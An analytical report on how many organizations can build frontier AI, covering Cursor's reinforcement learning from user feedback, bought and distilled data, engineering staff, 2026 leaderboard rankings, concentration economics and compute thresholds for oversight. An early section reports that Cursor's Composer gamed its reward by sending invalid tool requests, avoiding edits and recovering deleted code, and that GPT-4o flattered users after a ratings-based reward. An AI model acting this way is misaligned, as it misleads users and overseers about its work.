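Cursor's simplest model, Tab, suggests the next edit, which the developer accepts or ignores. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain trained Tab with reinforcement learning on these choices. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Developers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer to ignore.

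Cursor later did the same with Composer, its model for larger tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and sends it back to users. Developers kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups than with the previous version.

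These gains are real but small, though a modest number of users would be enough to measure them. If developers keep 80% of edits, a 2.28% relative improvement raises that share to 81.8%. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting that difference takes about 7,700 edits in each of the two test groups. Training on the feedback takes far more data, because individual reactions are noisy. A lab with a few thousand customers could therefore measure whether its model is getting better for them, but might struggle to improve it this way.

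Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor at first threw out examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by sending invalid requests when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it learned to ask the developer questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

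In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were using, and the new version flattered them and praised obviously bad plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The new version had done well on standard tests, and users in a trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

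The two cases differ largely because the companies measured different things. A developer who keeps an edit has usually seen the code work, while a person who clicks thumbs-up may only have enjoyed the answer. A lab without users avoids the risk of training its model to flatter people, but it also can't see what they do with the model after a conversation ends.

### Buying, generating and copying data

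A lab without users can pay experts for data. Meta had about 1,000 physicians help prepare health data for Muse Spark, according to VibeCodeHQ. *Life After Llama* reports that the model then led some health tests but fell short in coding and agent work. Bought data seems to help in the fields the lab buys it for. If each physician worked 40 hours at $200 an hour, which is only a guess, the bill was $8 million, or less than half a percent of what Thinking Machines raised in its first round. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of labs' total spending on data, so the cost of a full program of this kind is hard to know.

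Generated tasks are cheaper, and Cursor relies on them more than on data from its users. Jackson and colleagues write that simulated coding environments are the main way to train models like Composer. In one method, software deletes a feature from a real program that has a good set of tests, and the model has to write the feature again until the tests pass. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. The model found shortcuts in these tasks too, such as recovering the deleted code from leftover files.

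Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, close to the 64.8% of Claude Opus 4.7, a leading model, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor designed the benchmark to resemble its users' work, so the result favors Composer. Cursor built Composer on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 instead of pretraining its own model, as Chowdhry (2026) notes in *Cursor*. Small companies can do very well in one field this way, as long as others keep releasing strong open-weight base models.

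Distillation may save the most compute. Epoch AI cites a case in which DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models, made by Alibaba, on the outputs of its R1 model. The table shows the results on a hard high school math competition (AIME), an easier set of math problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
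| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model is only 4.5 points behind its teacher on MATH but 24 points behind on AIME, so easy tests can make distilled models look much better than they are. Still, the data is cheap. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, which would cost $100,000 at Claude Opus 5's price of $25 per million output tokens. At that price, the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have taken from Claude would be worth $2.5 million.

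Epoch AI's essay tentatively concludes that distillation makes a lab's compute go several times further, though not ten times. If it went four times as far, the small lab in the formula would have an effective K of 0.2 instead of 0.05, and with an elasticity of 0.5 its maximum pace would rise from 10% to 40% of the leader's. No amount of extra talent could bring as large an improvement in that case.

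Leading labs can stop others from distilling their models by detecting the copying or by keeping their best models private. The copying lab also has to do much of the reinforcement learning itself, since a model needs its own trial and error to reason well in unfamiliar settings. Even perfect distillation only passes on what the teacher model has already learned, so it is a poor substitute for users or experts if a lab wants to lead.

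### What the engineers do

The papers that introduced leading models have had longer and longer author lists. The Atari paper had seven authors.

| Model | Year | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 280 |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | more than 500 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | about 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | about 3,300 |

Author counts are only a rough guide to team size because companies credit people differently. DeepSeek's list includes data annotators and business staff, and Google's evidently includes almost everyone who worked on the model. But Gemini 2.5 has about 16 times as many authors as DeepSeek-V3, and crediting practices are very unlikely to explain all of that difference. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that staff numbers at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

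Much of the extra work has little to do with new ideas. Meta's Llama 3 paper reports that a training run on about 16,000 GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. The chips in a large run work in step, so one broken chip can halt all the others until software removes it, reloads a recent copy of the model and resumes training. Meta's engineers had automated this so well that they had to do significant manual work only three times, and the cluster was still training more than 90% of the time.

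If each stop in the Llama 3.1 405B training run had wasted an hour, the run would have lost about a third of its time. If each had wasted ten minutes, it would have lost about 5%. The run took 30.8 million chip-hours, worth about $69 million at $2.25 each, so the difference is roughly $19 million, enough to pay many engineers.

Other engineers collect and clean data, build the simulated computers where agents practice, and write the software that serves the model. Cursor's five-hour cycle needs people at every step, from the code that records what a developer does to the system that puts a new version online.

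A small lab can get some of this from other companies. Cursor trained Composer on the systems of Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for others. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, people from both companies explain that the training environment had to closely match a real user's computer, because the model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake one. Pay isn't the main obstacle to hiring engineers. Five hundred of them at $1 million a year each would cost $500 million a year, less than 4% of the rent on a gigawatt of computing power. But a lab that hired that many would no longer be small, and it would have to manage them.

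A lab also needs more engineers when it uses more chips at once. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. At the failure rate Meta reported, a run of that size would stop about once a day, which a few good engineers could handle. A run would stop every half hour on 100,000 chips, and about every four minutes on a gigawatt of H100s. Thinking Machines, which has lost a third of its team, is due to start receiving its gigawatt in early 2027.

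## How many organizations can build the most advanced AI

By late 2026, three companies were building the best AI models, about seven were within six months of the leader, and at least thirteen were within a year. Nearly all of them sell products or belong to a rich company.

### The top five

On November 18, 2026, the five best models on the Artificial Analysis index came from three companies. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gave Google's newest model 61 points, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. An older Google model followed with 60 points and an older Anthropic model with 59.

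The top five labs extend much further down the list than the top five models. Moonshot, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, are the contenders for fourth and fifth place. Moonshot's best model scored 46 and Meta's scored 44.

Rankings change quickly. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a consultancy's copy of the scores, gives the rankings for June, and Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gives them for August. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) covers early September.

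| Date in 2026 | Order on the index |
|---|---|
| June 7 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, MiniMax |
| August 12 | Anthropic, then OpenAI and SpaceXAI level, then Moonshot |
| Early September | Meta's best model third, Google's best model tenth |
| October 27 | Anthropic and OpenAI hold all top five places, Google next |
| November 18 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |

Anthropic and OpenAI stayed at or near the top throughout, while Google, SpaceXAI and Meta traded places behind them. Google fell to tenth because its flagship model, due in June, had not come out. Because it had kept funding research, it was back in third place eleven weeks later. A lab that depends on funding rounds might have had to raise money in that time.

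Arena, where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, gives a different top five. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that in the week of November 16, Google had the top three places and Meta the fourth. Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd. But Kimi K3 was only 39 rating points below the leader, so voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Arena measures which answers people prefer, and on ordinary requests many models are now hard to tell apart. The index uses long, difficult tasks, so it is a better guide to which labs can build the most advanced systems.

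### Within six months and within a year

A lab is within six months of the leader if its best model is at least as good as any model that existed six months ago. In early June the best model was Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 61 points on the scale used at the time.

The scale has become harder since then. Grok 4.3's score fell from 53 in June to 38 in August, and the score of Meta's first Muse Spark fell from 52 in April to 43 in August. June's leader would probably have scored in the 50s on the August scale. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August, Kimi K3 scored just under that, and a Meta model reached 62 in September, so those three labs are within six months. Alibaba almost certainly is too, because its small Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 in August and its much larger Qwen3.8 Max matched the leaders on two of the index's tests.

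DeepSeek, Z.ai and Thinking Machines are harder to place. Their best models score between 31 and 33 on the current version of the index, well above Qwen 3.8 27B's 20. They would therefore probably have beaten June's leader on the August tests. But open-weight models lost more points than closed ones when the index moved to version 5, and June's leader was a closed model.

An organization is within a year of the frontier if it has matched the best model of late November 2025, which scored about 49 on the version of the index that Artificial Analysis launched in January 2026. MiniMax and Xiaomi passed that by June, and Reflection's Beam passes it under any reasonable conversion of its score. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra falls just short. Other companies, such as Tencent, may also qualify, so the count of thirteen is a minimum.

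| Lab | Sells AI products | Rich parent | Closest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Top three |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Top three |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Top three |
| Moonshot | Yes | No | Within six months, probably top five |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Within six months, probably top five |
| SpaceXAI | Yes | Yes | Within six months, possibly top five |
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes | Within six months |
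| DeepSeek | Yes | No longer | Six months or a little more |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | Six months or a little more |
| Thinking Machines | Yes | No | Six months or a little more |
| MiniMax | Yes | No | Within a year |
| Xiaomi | Yes | Yes | Within a year |
| Reflection AI | Almost nothing | No | Within a year |

Reflection is the only one of the thirteen with neither a rich parent company nor a real business, and it is in the group furthest from the leader. Safe Superintelligence, Ineffable and AMI Labs have released no model, so nobody can rank them. No lab is now near the top without customers or a parent company. But the table does not prove that a lab needs products to get close to the frontier, because a lab with a good model has a strong reason to sell it, and DeepSeek was already close when it sold hardly anything.

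### The economic case for a handful

Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the market for large AI models might end up with very few suppliers, mainly because of how costs are structured. A company pays a very large sum to train a model once, a smaller sum to adapt it to each field, and little for each answer it sells. The more it sells, the less training adds to the cost of each answer. One model can also write code, check contracts and plan holidays, so a company that sells to every industry can spread its training costs more widely than a specialist can.

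Anthropic's accounts give an idea of how strong this effect is. In the first half of 2026 the company spent about $6 billion on research compute and had $16.3 billion in sales, so it spent about 37 cents on research compute per dollar of sales. A rival doing the same research with a tenth of the sales would have spent about $3.70 per dollar.

Limited access to chips is another reason few organizations can build the most advanced AI. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-center GPUs in early 2024, and they expected access to computing power to remain a bottleneck. Good researchers also prefer employers with plenty of chips, so labs short of chips also struggle to hire them. But a dominant chip supplier does not want to depend on three customers, which weakens this argument. Nvidia has invested in many of the new labs, presumably in part for this reason.

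A textbook model of competition shows roughly how many companies the market can pay for. Suppose that buyers spend a total of S a year on AI, that *n* equal companies share the market without undercutting each other all the way down to cost, and that each company pays F a year for research. In the standard version, each company earns S ÷ n² before research costs, so the largest number that can break even is:

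n = √(S ÷ F)

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of $108 billion. If F is $25 billion, about what OpenAI probably spends on research compute this year, n is 2.1. Two companies would each earn $27 billion before research costs, just enough to cover their research. Three would each earn $12 billion and lose $13 billion after paying for research.

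The calculation leaves out Google's AI sales and everyone else's, as well as parent companies and investors who will pay for losses. Still, it shows why growth alone doesn't make room for more labs. If S and F grow at the same rate, n doesn't change, and OpenAI's revenue and compute budget have both roughly tripled in a year.

Heads of leading labs have expressed similar views. Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that he expected the industry to look like cloud computing, which has three large suppliers, maybe four, because so few companies have the money and expertise to enter. In June 2023, an investor in India asked Sam Altman whether a small team with $10 million could build something like OpenAI's models. Altman said it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI that way, but that people should try anyway. Both men run companies that benefit if investors believe few others can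 compete.

### The case for many

The past three years don't fit the theory very well. Korinek and Vipra's first draft, circulated in September 2023, described a market with one clear leader, OpenAI's GPT-4. Fourteen months later, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4 on the leaderboard now called Arena. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, had gone from nothing to the top three in 17 months. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter.

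Competition also seemed fierce enough in 2024 to wipe out profits, with the leading labs' prices barely covering the cost of running their models. That could itself have led to concentration, because companies that never recover their training costs eventually give up. But by 2026, Anthropic's sales were more than five times its estimated cost of serving customers. The top three or four labs therefore have a good business, which pays for their next models and also attracts newcomers.

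The best argument for many builders is that copying an old result gets cheaper very quickly. Better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, and each dollar buys about 1.3 times more computing power every year. Together they make last year's best model about four times cheaper to match. The leaders, meanwhile, have been spending about three times more each year on their largest runs, according to an estimate that Korinek and Vipra cite. The leader's run a year ago therefore cost a third of today's, and a follower can now repeat it for a quarter of that, or a twelfth of what the leader is spending now. In general:

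lag in years = ln(leader's spending ÷ follower's spending) ÷ ln(12)

| Follower's spending on its run | Expected lag |
|---|---|
| A third of the leader's | 5 months |
| A tenth | 11 months |
| A hundredth | 22 months |

In practice, followers trail by less than the formula predicts. If a leading model's final run cost $500 million, Inkling's $28 million run should have left Thinking Machines about 14 months behind, but it was about eight months behind. The formula leaves out both what followers learn from the leaders and the cost of the experiments a lab has to run if it wants to lead.

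Both sides can point to good evidence because the number of labs within a year of the frontier can keep growing while the number at the very top stays at three. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reported that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had almost completely closed. But on the harder tests that Artificial Analysis adopted in October, the gap was 19 points by mid-November.

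New funding could still change how many organizations can build the most advanced AI. The neolabs' combined $40 billion would match OpenAI's research compute spending for about a year and a half, but it is spread over more than 40 labs.

### Too far ahead to catch?

Anthropic made a much stronger prediction in 2023, when it was small and looking for money. In a pitch to investors that TechCrunch reported on that April, the company said that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." It expected those models to begin automating large parts of the economy.

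The forecast can't be fully judged yet, because its "subsequent cycles" start in 2027. But the lead was not secure in 2026. SpaceXAI caught up with OpenAI in August, and Meta, whose models had been poor a year earlier, reached third place in September. Google had one of the best models of late 2025, fell behind both of them, and then recovered.

But all three had huge resources from other businesses. No lab without such resources has caught up with the leaders since Anthropic did, and the leaders' advantage over the best open-weight model grew in the autumn. If the leaders' own AI speeds up their research, as OpenAI's figures on its agents suggest it is starting to, the forecast may be right for small labs but wrong for giant companies.

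Anthropic had an obvious motive for telling investors that they had little time to invest. But it also acted on the forecast and is now one of the leading AI companies.

### How many models will pass a threshold

Governments usually classify models by training compute, because it is easier to measure than ability. The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The US government chose 10^26 for its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules that the Trump administration scrapped in May 2025.

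In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models would pass such thresholds. They assumed that the total compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and that 40% of it would go to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of each year's largest took about 90% of training compute. Then they counted how many models could be trained with each share.

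These are their middle forecasts. The columns for absolute thresholds are running totals, and the last column counts only the models released that year.

| Year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | Within a factor of 10 of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 2 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 10 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 27 | 15 |

The forecast for the end of 2028 is highly uncertain, with a 90% range of 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

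An absolute threshold stays where it is while everyone's computers improve, so more models pass it every year. A threshold set relative to the largest model moves up with the leader, and the count stays flat. The arithmetic is simple. Call the largest model's share of all training compute *s*. The models within a factor of ten of it take 90% of the compute, and under the assumed pattern their average size is about 0.39 of the largest. The number of them is then:

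0.9 ÷ (0.39 × s) ≈ 2.3 ÷ s

Total compute cancels out, so its growth doesn't affect the result. The middle of the range that Kumar and Manning used for *s* is about 16%, which gives 14 or 15 models a year.

The share *s* of all training compute that the largest run takes also limits how many organizations can train at that scale. At most two developers can if the run takes half, and up to 20 can if it takes 5%. Kumar and Manning leaned toward expecting more developers in future and named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers, but Inflection had given up building its own leading models a year before they published.

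Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar numbers with a somewhat different method. It projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and 235 by 2030. Only about 11 models released in 2030 would be within a factor of ten of the largest. Both studies rely on Epoch's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

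The database counts models, and one organization can build several. Google released four models in seven weeks this autumn, and if each leading lab trains three large models a year, five labs could produce 15 in a year. Epoch also leaves out models that their developers never made public.

### FutureSearch's forecast for six neolabs

FutureSearch forecasts when the new labs will join the frontier. To qualify, a lab that releases models must reach the top five on a recognized index. A lab that doesn't release models, such as Safe Superintelligence, can qualify if reporting and independent experts establish that its model is good enough. FutureSearch first published this table in August 2026 and revised the page after Reflection released Beam on October 16. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

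| Lab | Compute at end of 2028, gigawatts | First frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | 0.29 (0.06 to 1.09) | April 2031 (November 2027 to July 2039) |
| Reflection AI | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.6) | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) |
| Thinking Machines | 0.9 (0.15 to 1.8) | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 0.16 (0.025 to 0.75) | October 2036 (August 2029 to never) |
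| Discovery Loop | 0.21 (0.01 to 1.15) | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) |
| AMI Labs | 0.028 (0.003 to 0.21) | June 2039 (September 2030 to never) |

FutureSearch has since become more pessimistic about computing power, so the dates in the table may be slightly early. In a late November update, it put Thinking Machines at 0.7 gigawatts and Ineffable at 0.11, then lowered both a little further because startups were finding it harder to finance hardware. It also slightly lowered the upper end of its range for Safe Superintelligence.

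Even the older compute figures add up to only 1.7 gigawatts for all six labs, less than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. The total could well be higher, since each range extends much further above the central estimate than below it.

The date ranges are so wide that the middle forecasts mean little on their own. Safe Superintelligence, Reflection and Thinking Machines each have at least a 10% chance of building a frontier model by the end of July 2028, which is still worth something to an investor with shares in several of them. If their chances were independent, there would be at least a 27% chance that one or more succeeds by then. They aren't really independent, because all three would suffer if investors lost interest in AI or if the leading labs pulled away.

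The forecast for the other three is partly a result of the definition. A world model or a game-playing program can succeed greatly without appearing on an index of language tasks, and FutureSearch concedes that AMI's success would barely register on its measures. The index has also been through several revisions since July, so it is hard to take any date in the late 2030s very literally.

### What the count means for oversight

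If only three companies could build the most advanced AI, governments could oversee it more easily. Three sets of auditors could watch them all, and three chief executives could agree to slow down. But a few people would also hold a great deal of power, and Korinek and Vipra warn that control of AI able to do any intellectual work could bring power well beyond the economy.

With thirteen builders, or thirty, no company has that much control, but something can go wrong in more places. If each lab had a 2% chance of a serious accident each year (a made-up figure), the chance of at least one accident in a year would be 6% with three labs and 23% with thirteen.

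The choice of threshold determines whom regulators supervise. Kumar and Manning point out that under an absolute threshold, regulators have more models to supervise every year, while a relative one keeps their workload steady. The argument for an absolute threshold is that a model able to help someone make a weapon remains dangerous even after a rival trains a bigger one. But better methods and distillation keep reducing the compute needed for dangerous abilities, so a fixed threshold can cover harmless models while missing dangerous ones.

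Labs without products raise a separate problem, because many rules apply only when a company releases a model. The EU's AI Act imposes duties once a developer puts a model on the market and largely exempts earlier research and testing. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations. But only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must write the main safety plans and report on the risks of models used only inside the company. A lab with $8 billion in the bank and no sales falls below that threshold, and it would have to publish a report on its model only when it deployed the model.

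Safe Superintelligence could reach the compute threshold quite easily. The 135,000 or so H100s it could afford to rent would complete a run of 10^26 calculations in about five weeks. Only the company and perhaps its suppliers know whether it has done so. A model that stays inside a lab can't help criminals who have no access to it, but somebody could steal it, or it could do damage through its own work there. The company's founders think staying out of the market protects their safety work, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

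Voluntary agreements leave the same gap. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The six companies include the builders of the current top five models, and probably every American lab within six months of the leader except perhaps Thinking Machines. They include no neolab, although Nvidia and Google have invested in several, and no Chinese company, although six of the thirteen labs within a year of the leader are Chinese.

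Adding the neolabs to the agreement would be cheap, since an audit costs very little next to a billion dollars of chips. Noticing a new builder that nobody has invited is harder. Chip suppliers are the most promising source of this information, because a lab that releases nothing still has to rent or buy its computers, and only a few companies provide them on this scale. Google Cloud and Nvidia, for example, know roughly how much computing power Safe Superintelligence has. A rule requiring suppliers to report very large customers would cover even a lab that releases nothing, unless it spread its work over many suppliers or trained in a country without the rule.
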